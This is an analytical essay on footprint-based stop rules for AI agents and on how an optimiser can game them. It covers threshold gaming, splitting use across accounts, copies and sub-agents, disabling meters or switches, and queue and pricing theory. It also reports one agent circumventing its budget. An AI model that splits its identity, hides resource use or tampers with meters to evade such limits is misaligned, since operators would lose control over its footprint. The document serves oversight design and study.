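# How AI systems can game limits on their resource use, and which stop rules resist it

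## What a footprint-based stop rule is, and what counts as gaming it

A footprint-based stop rule halts or slows an AI system once its resource use passes a fixed limit. The resources may be computing time, money, accounts on a service, or running copies of the system itself. Such rules mainly concern AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can rent processors, open accounts or start other programs. An operator who cannot check every step an agent takes can still measure its resource use and end the run if that use exceeds a limit set in advance.

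The footprint is everything the system uses or controls that the operator means to limit, whether or not anyone measures it. The definition includes unmeasured resources because the stop rule responds only to a measured number, which can stay small while the footprint grows. A system that gets more done with more resources has a reason to expand its footprint without raising that number.

### Why limit resources at all

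The case for such a rule starts from Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including tendencies to acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, whatever their final goals, because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. For example, extra computing power lets a system run faster and for longer, and extra matter can go into backups and defences.

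Even an agent with a modest goal can have a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check is less useful than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it still has a reason to acquire more.

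A limit on resources may also reduce the harm from a badly specified goal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that the instruction to cure a person's cancer is compatible with killing her and destroying all her cells. The standard repair is to add clauses about what the system must not do, but the list has to grow as the system becomes more powerful. A resource limit avoids the list. If most ways of doing great harm in pursuit of a bad goal need a lot of computing, money or copies of the system, then capping those things bounds the harm without anyone having to foresee its form. This is not guaranteed, because the cap helps only with harms that grow with resources, and an agent can delete a database or send a ruinous message with a few seconds of computing.

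How far the premise about resources applies is disputed. Its formal core is quite limited. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if a larger set of feasible policies contains a smaller one, and the old options keep their value and have no new drawbacks, then the best value attainable in the larger set is at least as high as in the smaller. Acquiring resources in practice takes time and may provoke a response, and when those effects are counted, having more is not always better. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent whose goals an observer knows nothing about and finds that power, which resources increase, is useful for most goals in a precise sense. He also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, so the result may predict rather little.

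Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that even though resources would help with many goals, this does not show that agents will pursue them, let alone to a catastrophic degree. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others.

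These objections have some force against the argument that AI systems will by default seek power over humanity. The case for a stop rule needs only a much weaker premise, that at least one agent, on one task, would gain from using more than the limit allows. The remark about the bank still applies, though, because an agent that would gain from evading a limit may or may not do so, depending on what else it values.

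### What the earlier proposals would measure

Limiting an AI system without perfecting its goal is an old idea, but the early proposals differ in what they would limit. Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is a bounded score for the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. To estimate R, the system compares the world as it expects it to be with a world in which nobody ever switched it on. It makes the comparison across millions or even billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The system's own electricity consumption cannot be one of them, because that differs between the two worlds merely because the system is running. The consumption of a whole county could be, if the system's share is likely to vanish in the noise. So this penalty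 leaves out the very thing that a footprint rule counts.

It also works by degrees, with no cut-off. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large μ, at which the system does nothing, and lowering it until the system does something useful. They judged this unsafe because the next small reduction might take the system from doing nothing to behaving dangerously, skipping the useful range. They also noted that a series of low-impact systems might together have a large impact, a risk that matters for stop rules too.

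*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post written in response to Armstrong's ideas, is the early proposal closest to a limit on computing. It proposes penalising the computing power that a system uses to solve its problem. In the worked example, the system must find, in the least possible time, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of collecting 10,080 paperclips, so it has no reason to make itself more intelligent than the job requires. The author admitted that loopholes remain. The plan might be a slightly modified copy of the system's own source code with the penalty removed, which would do the heavy computing after the timed search had ended. A reader identified this as the familiar problem of the sub-agent, a separate process or system that an agent creates or directs to work on its goal. In the example as first set up, the penalty also does not cover the computing done by a separate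 predictor, which has unlimited resources and judges whether each plan would succeed.

*Self-shutdown AI*, an entry in a contest for alignment ideas, proposes a way to limit resource use without measuring anything. Its author was worried about a system that decides its problem is very hard and hijacks the world's computing power to solve it. The proposed system's goal is instead to get itself switched off as soon as possible, and a correct solution to the problem switches it off. The author hoped this would make gathering resources a waste of time. However, the post lists a case in which the system reasons that the first step towards any goal, including shutdown, is to collect as many resources as possible.

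Proposals for bounded AI limit a system's abilities. Designers would aim for a system that is strong in one domain but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe, and would make sure that people can interrupt it in time. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, fits this description fairly well. Applying such a bound would require measuring the system's capabilities across domains, rather than how much computing or money it uses on a given day.

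*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine when certain conditions hold. One is an emergency button. Another stops the agent after a maximum number of time steps, in case its human overseers can no longer act. The last stops it when a measure of its ability to achieve goals rises above a maximum, to guard against a sudden explosion of intelligence. Running time is a resource, so the time limit is a simple footprint rule.

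Some current guidance has a similar aim but takes the form of an instruction. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2025) include "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. Neither phrase sets a numerical limit, so a model cannot game the rule by staying just below one, but there is also no automatic halt when the model goes too far.

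### The parts of a stop rule

For example, an agent might rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The operator's rule stops the agent when one account uses more than 100 GPU-hours in a calendar day.

This short rule contains several separate choices. We can take the footprint to be all the computing that the agent uses or directs, on any account or machine. The meter is the instrument or record that expresses part of that footprint as a number, here the provider's usage record for each account. The unit of account is the entity for which the operator totals use before comparing it with the limit. Here it is an account, but it could be a single process or an owner with many accounts. The window is the period the total covers, here a day from midnight to midnight. The threshold is 100. The response is a complete stop,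 though another operator might choose a throttle, which slows the system gradually. The trigger is the rule that compares the metered number with the threshold and sets off the response.

Some notation makes the weak point visible. Let m(a, d) be the metered GPU-hours of account a on day d, and let n(d) be the computing the agent uses that day without any meter recording it. The trigger fires when

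m(a, d) > 100 for some account a,

while the footprint for the day is

F(d) = Σₐ m(a, d) + n(d).

The trigger does not include F. The operator assumes that if each m(a, d) is small, F(d) is small as well. That holds for an agent with a single account and no other source of computing, but it fails once the agent has many accounts or can find computing that no meter records. A daily limit also lets a single account use up to 3,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, which may be far more than the operator intended.

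The agent's side of the example needs a value function. Suppose that x GPU-hours a day are worth 20√x to the agent and cost it 0.5x, so that its net value is

V(x) = 20√x − 0.5x.

Returns diminish because of the square root. The first hour is worth 20, but four hours are worth only 40 and a hundred only 200. With no rule, the agent adds hours until one more is worth only what it costs. One more hour is worth 10/√x, which equals 0.5 when √x = 20, so the agent would use 400 GPU-hours a day, for a net value of 400 − 200 = 200. Held to 100 hours, it gets 200 − 50 = 150, so an effective limit lowers its net value by 50 a day.

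The figure of 400 depends on the price of computing. If the price falls to zero, V(x) keeps rising forever and no amount of computing is enough, as with Bostrom's paperclip agent.

### Four ways to respond to the limit

The example agent can respond to the rule in ways that are similar in some respects and very different in others. The table gives one day's figures for each response, assuming that extra accounts cost nothing to open.

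| Response | Metered GPU-hours | Footprint | Net value | Meter and switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using less | 64 on one account | 64 | 128 | Both work |
| Using the full allowance | 100 on one account | 100 | 150 | Both work |
| Threshold gaming | 100 on each of four accounts | 400 | 200 | Both work |
| Disabling the meter or switch | No longer reliable, or no longer able to stop anything | 400 | 200 | At least one fails |

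An agent that uses less drops the least valuable part of its work and stops at 64 hours, which is what an operator who wants a small footprint hopes for. On an ordinary day, V alone would never lead the agent to do this, because 150 is more than 128. The agent would also have to value something else, such as the operator's evident wish that it use little. Thorstad's bank example illustrates that agents can have such values, but it doesn't guarantee that this one does.

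Using the full allowance needs no special explanation. The operator said 100 and the agent took 100.

Threshold gaming means keeping the metered number at or below the threshold while the footprint that the operator meant to limit exceeds it. In the table, the agent spreads 400 hours over four accounts. Every usage record is accurate, and the switch would work if anything triggered it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a wider class of behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. Threshold gaming belongs to this class, with a stop rule in place of the objective. It does not require intent to deceive. An optimiser that ranks its plans by net value will choose the four-account plan because 200 is more than 150, and it need not represent the limit as something to get around.

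A different kind of failure occurs when the agent disables the meter or the switch, by altering the usage record or making the stop command ineffective. A commenter on the forum version of *Specification gaming* makes a similar distinction for reward functions, arguing that capturing what the designer wants is a matter of design, keeping the agent from tampering with the result is a matter of implementation, and a safe system needs both. A stop rule also needs both, because protecting the usage record from changes does nothing about four accurate records of 100 hours each, and a better choice of unit doesn't help if the agent can rewrite the total.

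It is harder to tell what counts as gaming when the agent measures its own impact. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that a system which judges its impact with its own model of the world has an incentive to change that model so that its estimated impact is low. This is best classed with disabling the meter, because the estimate no longer tracks what the designers meant it to measure.

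There is no such difference in mechanism between using the full allowance and threshold gaming, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose the operator opens two accounts for the agent, one for a translation project and one for cleaning up a database, and the agent uses 100 GPU-hours on each. The agent has hidden nothing. Is this gaming?

An agent might run two projects that each use 100 GPU-hours a day, the most the limit allows for one project. Whether this is threshold gaming depends on why the operator introduced the limit. If the operator wanted to keep any project from crowding out the others on a shared cluster, it is not gaming, because each project stays within 100 hours. If the operator wanted to keep any agent from using more than 100 GPU-hours a day before a human had looked at its work, it is gaming, because the agent uses 200. The records and the agent's reasoning may be identical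 in both cases.

So an investigator needs both the metered numbers and knowledge of which footprint the threshold was meant to limit to identify threshold gaming. An agent trying in good faith to comply also needs to know the intended footprint. The operator could make it explicit by writing that no agent may use more than 100 GPU-hours a day in total, but would then need a meter that adds up each agent's use across all its accounts.

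## Why an optimiser settles just below the limit

Suppose the operator has such a meter, which gives a single total for all the computing the example agent uses. The agent will still use 100 GPU-hours a day, or slightly less. It would gain from every hour up to 400, so its best choice is the largest amount the rule allows.

### What one more hour is worth

Finding that choice is a problem in constrained optimisation, which means making something as large as possible while respecting a limit. The agent maximises V(x) = 20√x − 0.5x with x no greater than 100. The standard method puts a price s on the limit and looks for an x and an s that satisfy

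V′(x) = s, s ≥ 0, x ≤ 100 and s(100 − x) = 0.

V′(x), the slope of V, is the net value of one more hour. It equals 10/√x − 0.5, which at 100 hours is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so s is 0.5. This is the shadow price, the value to the agent of one more unit of a limited resource when it is at the limit. The agent already pays 0.5 for each hour of computing, and it would gain from paying almost another 0.5 for permission to use one more. The shadow price is higher when the limit is tighter. For example, it is 1.5 at 25 hours and about 0.17 at 225.

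Mathematicians call the last condition, s(100 − x) = 0, complementary slackness. It means that either the agent uses everything the limit allows, or raising the limit is worth nothing to it. With a limit of 500 hours, the agent would use only 400 and would gain nothing from a higher limit.

Many limits in practice never constrain the system. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent system called SPELL on four sets of tasks, with caps of $3 to $10 a task. No run reached its cap, and the most expensive cost $2.66 under a cap of $5, so we can't learn from these runs how SPELL would behave close to a cap.

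### Charges, fines and stops

Instead of forbidding the 101st hour, the operator could charge for it. Let the charge be p for every hour above 100. The agent then adds hours until one more is worth only its full cost, 10/√x = 0.5 + p, which gives

x = (10/(0.5 + p))²

whenever that is more than 100. A charge of 0.2 moves the agent from 400 hours to about 204, and a charge of 0.4 moves it to about 123. At 0.5 the formula gives exactly 100, and any higher charge also leaves the agent at 100, because the charge does not apply below that point. So the shadow price is also the smallest charge that holds the agent at the limit. An operator who doesn't know the agent's value function doesn't know this number either, and a charge that holds one agent may be too low for another with a more valuable task.

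Economists worked out much of this for taxes and benefits. They call a threshold a kink if the slope of the cost changes there, and a notch if the cost itself jumps. *Buenas Notches* gives a graduated income tax as an example of kinks, because the rate on the next unit of income changes at each bracket but the total tax does not jump. Its example of a notch is eligibility for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, because someone who earns slightly too much loses the whole benefit.

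The difference matters when agents want different amounts of computing. Suppose an agent values x hours at b√x and they still cost it 0.5x. With no rule it would use b² hours, so the example agent has b = 20. One possible rule is a charge of 0.2 for each hour above 100, and another is a flat fine of 8 for going above 100 at all. Under either rule, an agent that would otherwise use between 100 and 196 hours stops at 100. An agent that would otherwise use slightly more than 196 goes just past 100 under the charge. Under the fine it uses its full preferred amount, because once it has paid the fine, further hours add no penalty. The fine therefore leaves a gap between 100 and 196 hours where no agent settles, while the charge leaves no gap. The example agent would pay the fine and use 400 hours. Holding it at 100 would take a fine of 50.

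*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) states the general rule by comparing the choice a person would make with no extra cost and the choice they would make if the extra cost applied everywhere. If the choice without the cost is below the threshold, the person keeps that choice. If only the choice without the cost is above the threshold, the person settles exactly on the threshold. If both are above, the person moves to the choice made with the cost, unless avoiding a lump-sum cost makes the threshold better. For the example agent under a charge of 0.2, the two choices are 400 and 204, and it moves to 204.

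A stop rule is a notch whose size depends on how much the agent loses by being stopped. If the provider refuses the next hour but the account works again at midnight, the agent loses almost nothing by hitting the limit and has no need to stop itself. If the stop also ends the agent's project, the agent loses 150 for every day the project still had to run. If, in that case, the meter updates only at midnight, the agent could use 400 hours before anything stopped it. It would gain 50 that day and lose at least 150 afterwards, so exceeding the limit is worthwhile only on the project's last day, when there are no later days to lose.

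Unlike all of these rules, Armstrong and Levinstein's impact penalty applies from the first unit. An example shows when they were right to fear lowering its weight μ in small steps. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact, a useful plan scores 0.5 with an impact of 1, and a dangerous plan scores 1 with an impact of 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing once μ falls below 0.5. The dangerous plan beats the useful one only when μ falls below (1 − 0.5)/(10 − 1), or about 0.056, so designers can cut μ roughly ninefold from 0.5 before the AI switches to the dangerous plan. If the dangerous plan has an impact of only 1.5, it beats doing nothing as soon as μ falls below 0.67, and the AI never chooses the useful plan. Gradual adjustment is safe only if dangerous plans have a much larger measured impact than useful ones, and if the steps are small relative to the range of μ in which the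 useful plan wins.

### Why the readings spread out below the limit

An agent can rarely control its metered use to the last hour. Suppose the reading differs from the planned amount, x, by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 hours, and the agent loses 150, one day's net value at the limit, if it is stopped. The agent then maximises V(x) − 150P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the reading exceeds 100. Its best plan is to use about 88 hours, which gives it about a 0.7 per cent chance of being stopped. With a standard deviation of 1 hour, the best plan is about 97 hours, so a more accurate meter brings a careful agent closer to the limit.

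Some of the uncertainty comes from the work itself. *BAMAS* (2025) presents a way to build multi-agent systems that stay within a cost budget, but it treats occasional overruns as inevitable because the cost of a run varies by chance. On a set of mathematics problems, the worst case was 30 overruns, or 3 per cent of the tasks. Some work also comes in jobs that can't be divided. If every useful job takes the example agent 30 GPU-hours, it will stop at 90.

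For these reasons, a cluster below a threshold is usually a hump with a soft edge, and the empty range above a notch may fill in. According to *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, a diffuse cluster with no empty range is typical in data on people, and errors and frictions can explain it. A blurred cluster is therefore weak evidence that nobody was optimising, which complicates statistical tests for bunching.

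### Selection, training and planning

A system can end up near the limit without representing the limit. Suppose the operator runs a thousand simple programs, each using a fixed amount between 20 and 400 hours a day. The operator shuts down every program that uses more than 100 hours and copies the most productive of the rest. The most productive survivors use almost 100 hours, so after several rounds most of the population does too. This happens through selection alone, without any program changing its usage or learning about the rule.

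Training can produce the same result within one system. Suppose a developer rewards the agent with V(x) and subtracts 1 for each hour over 100. At 60 hours, one more hour adds about 0.79 to the reward, so training pushes use up. At 101 hours, one more hour lowers the reward by about 0.5, so training pushes use back down. The agent learns to use about 100 hours, though it may have no representation of the penalty that led it to do so.

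An agent that plans with knowledge of the rule calculates how close to the limit it can go. Selection or training can instead leave a program with a habit of using 100 hours. The two behave differently when the operator changes the limit. If the operator lowers it to 50 hours overnight and announces the change, the planner can use 50 the next day, while the program with the habit will still try to use 100 and be stopped.

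*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, varied the time budget stated to the model Claude Opus 5.5 while keeping the task and tools the same. Opus read its deadline early in a run and paced its work to fit, which suggests that it was planning. However, it did not plan to use all of its time. With a four-hour limit, it often finished an aircraft design after about an hour. Two GPT models in the same tests worked right up to the limit.

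Telling an agent about a limit and enforcing the limit are separate interventions. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on coding agents that compares ways of communicating a budget under an identical enforced cap. It justifies this design by arguing that an ordinary table of costs and results under a cap can't show what the cap caused, because a run that failed at low cost for reasons unrelated to the cap looks the same as one that failed because the cap stopped it.

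### Cost targets in RoboPhD

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (Borthwick, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of a system working up to a limit. Borthwick's system, RoboPhD, combines selection with planning. A language model writes a program that calls other language models to answer questions. RoboPhD then compares three such programs on a fresh batch of questions: the previous winner, the new program and one of the next best. The first model reads the results and writes another candidate. After about 14 to 23 rounds, RoboPhD ships the top-ranked program.

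The operator sets a target cost per question, τ, and each program's score on a batch of n questions is

S = (100/n) × [Σqᵢ − max(0, (c̄ − τ)/λ)].

Here qᵢ is the quality of answer i, from 0 to 1, and c̄ is the average cost per question. There is no penalty for an average cost up to τ. Beyond τ, each further λ dollars of average cost cancels one fully correct answer in the batch, so a smaller λ means a steeper penalty. The score therefore has a kink at τ, and 1/λ corresponds to the overage charge p in the example. In one run τ was 35.5 cents and λ was 3.55 cents. Borthwick gave the model this arithmetic in a table and told it that its primary goal was the score.

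Costs rose towards the target over successive rounds. In the run with the 35.5-cent target, the starting program cost 0.06 cents a question, the first rewrite 5.5 cents and the final program 27.8 cents, while the score rose from 0.05 to 0.47. In the four runs that Borthwick checked at several stages, cost and score both rose at every step. In another run, the model found that its early programs cost about 1.5 per cent of the target and wrote, "Cost is not a constraint; accuracy is the only lever." This is an example of complementary slackness.

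Whether the program exceeded its target depended partly on the slope of the penalty. In an early run with λ set at a third of τ, it went 14 per cent over. At that slope, the overrun cancels about 0.42 of a correct answer per batch, so it still raises the score if the extra spending yields one more correct answer every two batches. With λ at a tenth of τ, the same overrun would cancel 1.4 answers. Borthwick chose the steeper penalty, and he reports that in 23 runs with λ at or below a tenth of τ, no shipped program exceeded its target.

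That result is less secure than it sounds, because the 23 figures come from two meters. Borthwick uses the official cost for the nine programs he submitted to public leaderboards and his own measurement for the other fourteen. On DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, his meter records only 70 to 89 per cent of the official cost for programs that call several models. One unsubmitted DS-1000 program used 98.6 per cent of its target by his meter. If it calls several models and the same ratio holds, the official figure would be between 111 and 141 per cent of the target. The optimiser presumably kept the reading it trained on below the target, but a different meter might have put the same program over it.

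The runs also did not isolate the effect of the slope. Two of the submitted programs came from runs with λ at a third of τ. One used 89 per cent of its target. The other used 143 per cent, which Borthwick attributes to an error in the prices reported to the model. In a further run he set λ at about $50 against a target of 8 cents, which amounts to no penalty, and the program used only 15 per cent of the target. The model writing that program, Claude Opus 4.7, was an older one and may not have found good ways to spend more.

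Stronger models did find them. The table compares runs with the same task, target and ratio of λ to τ. PaperFindingBench tests scientific literature search. Two entries in a cell are from two separate runs.

| Model writing the programs | Share of target used, DS-1000 at $0.028 | Share of target used, PaperFindingBench at $0.355 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.2% and 50.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.1% | 49.0% |
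| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.9% and 98.6% | 78.5% |

All the DS-1000 figures here come from Borthwick's own meter, so the difference between the meters is unlikely to have produced the trend. But each cell has only one or two runs, and the trend does not continue neatly across other targets, where Fable 5.1 used 43 and 92 per cent and Fable 5.2 used between 73 and 83 per cent. Borthwick attributes the 43 per cent to a winning program that appeared early and beat nearly everything after it, which left little reason to use more. Fable 5.2's programs also used less of the target, 73 per cent instead of 83, when he let it build them from one language model instead of nine.

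RoboPhD also left safety margins. After Borthwick capped the evidence a program could submit at 2,500 characters per paper, one program cut its own evidence off at 2,400.

### Agents that leave their budget unspent

Other agents stop a long way short. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, gave six AI agents the job of improving a smaller language model. Each agent did five separate runs with $500 apiece for training, testing and other services. It could check its balance at any time, and when the money ran out the services stopped. GPT-6 Sol spent 6.5 per cent of its total allocation, GPT-6.1 Sol 34 per cent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 44 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 54 per cent, Claude Opus 5 76 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 83 per cent. (The figures leave out a run in which Opus 5 got round the budget.)

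More spending did not reliably lead to better results. Opus 5 came first overall while spending less than Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek beat Astra with less money. So the agents may have left funds unspent because they had run out of experiments worth paying for, as the example agent does at 400 hours.

A rerun with larger budgets makes it less convincing that Opus 5 stops because further spending is worthless. On a test of command-line work, it spent $440 of a $500 budget. With a $1,000 budget, it spent $869 and got a lower score. An agent that stops for that reason should not nearly double its spending when the limit doubles. Opus 5 spent about 88 per cent of the first budget and 87 per cent of the second, which looks more like planning around the budget and keeping some in reserve. With one run at each level, though, this could easily be chance.

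In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report underspending that was probably a mistake. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 for calls to the model. The agents could watch their spending, and their instructions encouraged them to use what remained. One spent just over a third of the money and the other about 40 per cent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing program had rejected the paper again. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents had little sense of how much they could do in the time left.

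When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution. The second set-up automatically restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left, so the result is not directly comparable with Opus's.

An agent can also run into a limit because it manages its budget badly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, to turn their abilities into a reusable program that needs few resources to run. The test software cut off 21 of the 60 runs because they had used up the budget. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs without the cut-off, some improved substantially, but the number of runs that fell short of what the underlying model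 could do directly dropped only from 48 to 47.

General ability does not seem to guarantee good budgeting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more budget a task would need. The correlation between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its budget was only about 0.35. Still, knowing about the budget can change behaviour considerably. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compares two agents that use the same model to answer questions by searching and browsing the web. The standard agent's accuracy stayed at 30.7 per cent for every budget of 30 tool calls or more. The agent designed to take account of its budget made more calls as the budget grew, and its accuracy rose from 29.8 per cent with a budget of 3 calls to 37.4 per cent with 200.

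The theory predicts that an agent will settle at the limit if more resources would help it, it can find ways to use them, and it manages its spending well. Many of these agents failed at least one of those conditions. Their unspent budgets are not good evidence of restraint, since the RoboPhD runs suggest that a more capable optimiser may find uses for what a weaker one leaves.

### When bunching is harmless

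Bunching just below a limit is harmless if the operator is happy for every agent to use its full allowance and the meter covers everything the limit was meant to control. RoboPhD's spending on model calls came close to meeting both conditions. Borthwick wanted the programs to use the money and designed the penalty so that they would.

An operator can run short of capacity if it sets a limit as a rarely needed backstop and plans for much lower use. Suppose a thousand agents share a cluster, each with a limit of 100 GPU-hours a day, and the operator has bought enough capacity for an average of 40. If the agents become better at finding work, demand can rise from 40,000 GPU-hours a day to 100,000 without triggering a stop, because no agent has exceeded its limit. The operator's mistake was to assume that use would stay well below the limit.

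Bunching also hides how much each agent would gain by getting round the limit. An agent that would use 105 hours with no rule and one that would use 400 both appear in the record at about 100. The first would gain almost nothing from a way round the limit. The second, which is the example agent, would gain about 33 a day from a second account with its own 100-hour limit. It would also gain from an unmetered hour at any price below 1, which is twice the normal price.

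## Splitting activity across accounts, copies and sub-agents

The operator limits each account to 100 GPU-hours a day, hoping to limit the example agent, but the agent can use 200 on the same task with a second account. It can also run a copy of itself under another account or start a sub-agent to do part of the work.

### Why a per-account limit rewards splitting

Let c(x) be what a rule costs an identity that uses x GPU-hours in a day. An identity is whatever the rule treats as a separate user, such as an account, a process or a copy. The cost may be a charge, or the value the agent loses when the rule stops it. Using x + y hours under one identity costs c(x + y), while dividing them between two costs c(x) + c(y). Splitting therefore never pays if

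c(x + y) ≤ c(x) + c(y) for all x and y.

The condition also covers three or more identities, because the agent can reach any division by repeatedly splitting one identity in two, and no such split lowers the total. A rule that meets the condition is split-proof, meaning that an agent gains nothing by dividing the same activity among several identities.

A threshold violates the condition. Under the example rule, c(x) is zero up to 100 hours and equals a loss L above that. An agent that uses 120 hours on one account loses L, but it loses nothing if it splits those hours evenly between two accounts. Increasing L doesn't help, because it makes splitting more valuable.

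Splitting works because each identity gets a free allowance, not because the stop is abrupt. Suppose a rule lets each identity use T hours without charge. An agent that wants z hours can divide them among z/T identities, rounded up, and avoid any charge, whatever the rule does above T. For example, a charge of 0.2 for each hour above 100 comes to 60 if the agent uses 400 hours on one account, and to zero if it divides them evenly among four. An agent also gains from splitting under a throttle that slows each account more and more steeply as its use grows.

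### How many accounts are worth opening

The example agent needs four accounts to reach its target of 400 hours. Each account adds less benefit than the one before, so whether the agent opens all four depends on what they cost.

| Accounts | GPU-hours a day | Net value before the cost of accounts | Gain from the last account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150.0 | – |
| 2 | 200 | 182.8 | 32.8 |
| 3 | 300 | 196.4 | 13.6 |
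| 4 | 400 | 200.0 | 3.6 |

If the first account is free and each extra one costs k a day, the agent opens a fourth only if k is below 3.6. If k is 10, it stops at three accounts and 300 hours. To remove any gain from splitting, k must exceed 32.8. A single registration fee would have to exceed about 985 to do the same for a 30-day project.

If computing were free and each account cost 10 a day, the agent would open far more accounts, 100 in all, and use 10,000 GPU-hours a day.

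Splitting can also waste computing, since separate copies have to exchange data and may repeat each other's work. Suppose extra accounts are free but the agent loses a fraction w of its computing whenever it splits its work. Its best net value from splitting is then 200(1 − w), which exceeds 150 if w is below a quarter. An operator could increase the loss by keeping the copies from communicating, if the isolation held. Tasks that can't be divided into parallel pieces offer only limited protection, because an agent that can save its progress can run the calculation for 100 hours on one account and continue from the same point on the next.

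### Only a linear charge resists both splitting and merging

An operator could make splitting unattractive by charging a fee for each account plus a fixed price per hour. Such a rule is split-proof, but it creates the opposite incentive. Two users who share an account pay the fee once, and the usage record no longer shows which of them used what. Merging never pays if c(x + y) ≥ c(x) + c(y). A rule that resists both manipulations must therefore satisfy

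c(x + y) = c(x) + c(y) for all x and y.

If the charge is never negative, the only rule that satisfies this equation is a fixed rate p per hour, so c(x) = px. Applying the equation repeatedly gives c(nx) = n·c(x) for any whole number n, so the charge for two hours is twice the charge for one, and the charge for half an hour is half as much. It follows that c(q) = q·c(1) for every positive fraction q. Since extra time never has a negative charge, c never falls as x rises. Any other number of hours x lies between fractions as close to it as we like, so c(x) lies between their charges and must equal x·c(1), which makes p = c(1).

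A linear charge has no free allowance and no cut-off. At a price of 0.5 an hour, on top of the 0.5 that computing already costs, the example agent uses 100 hours a day however many accounts it has. Its net value falls to 100 because it now pays for the hours that used to be free. But the charge doesn't cap use, so an agent that valued its work twice as highly would use 400 hours.

An operator who worries only about splitting has more options. For instance, if the hourly price falls as use grows, splitting use across accounts doesn't save money. But the heaviest users then pay the least per hour, which is a poor fit for a rule meant to limit heavy use.

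In economics, *Coalitional Manipulations and Generalized Proportional Rules* (Ju and Miyagawa, 2003) proves a corresponding result for dividing a fixed amount, such as a bankrupt firm's remaining assets, among people with claims on it. Division in proportion to claims is the only rule that hands out the whole amount, never gives anyone a negative share and leaves no gain from merging or splitting claims. This holds even if the last condition covers only merging two claims or splitting one in two.

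Their theorems also show when an allowance for each identity is safe. Suppose a fixed group of at least three claimants can shift claims among themselves. A rule can then give each claimant a base amount unrelated to its claim and divide the rest in proportion to the claims, without rewarding such shifts. Once claimants can create or merge identities, the base amounts have to be zero. A free 100 hours per account is a base amount. It may work if the operator decides which accounts exist, but not if the agent can open more.

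When the claims are requests, agents can game proportional division by inflating them. Ju and Miyagawa assume that claimants can rearrange their claims but not increase the total. An agent that wanted a larger share of a cluster could keep its single account and raise its request to 4,000 hours.

### Splitting a job in a queue

An operator might slow heavy users by making their jobs wait. The order of the queue then determines whether users gain by splitting their jobs. In *Split-Proof Probabilistic Scheduling*, Moulin (2004) considers users who divide a long job into shorter ones and report them under different aliases.

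Suppose a machine serves the shortest job first. An agent has a four-hour job and another user has a three-hour job, so the agent finishes at hour 7. If the agent splits its job into two-hour halves and submits them under different names, both run before the other user's job and the agent finishes at hour 4. Serving the longest job first rewards merging instead. Two users with two-hour jobs would wait behind a three-hour job, but they could run first by combining theirs into one four-hour job.

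*Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) proves that users can game any deterministic way of ordering jobs by splitting them, merging them or both. Random ordering can avoid this if users care only about their expected wait. Moulin's Proportional rule randomly picks the job to be served last, with probabilities proportional to size, then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. In the example, the agent's four-hour job comes last with probability 4/7. If the agent splits it in half, each half comes last with probability 2/7, so the chance that some part of its work comes last is still 4/7. The expected finishing time is about 5.7 hours either way. However, total delay under this rule can be up to twice the minimum possible.

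Cash transfers do not remove the conflict in a deterministic queue. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* shows that no system of transfers is both merge-proof and split-proof when a server runs the shortest jobs first and can see each job's length but not its owner. This is consistent with the result on linear charges, which covered only the cost of use. In a queue, a job's size also affects its place, so the transfers would have to offset that advantage too.

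### Why the operator cannot simply count owners

Pooling an agent's accounts would remove the gain from splitting, provided that someone can tell which accounts belong together.

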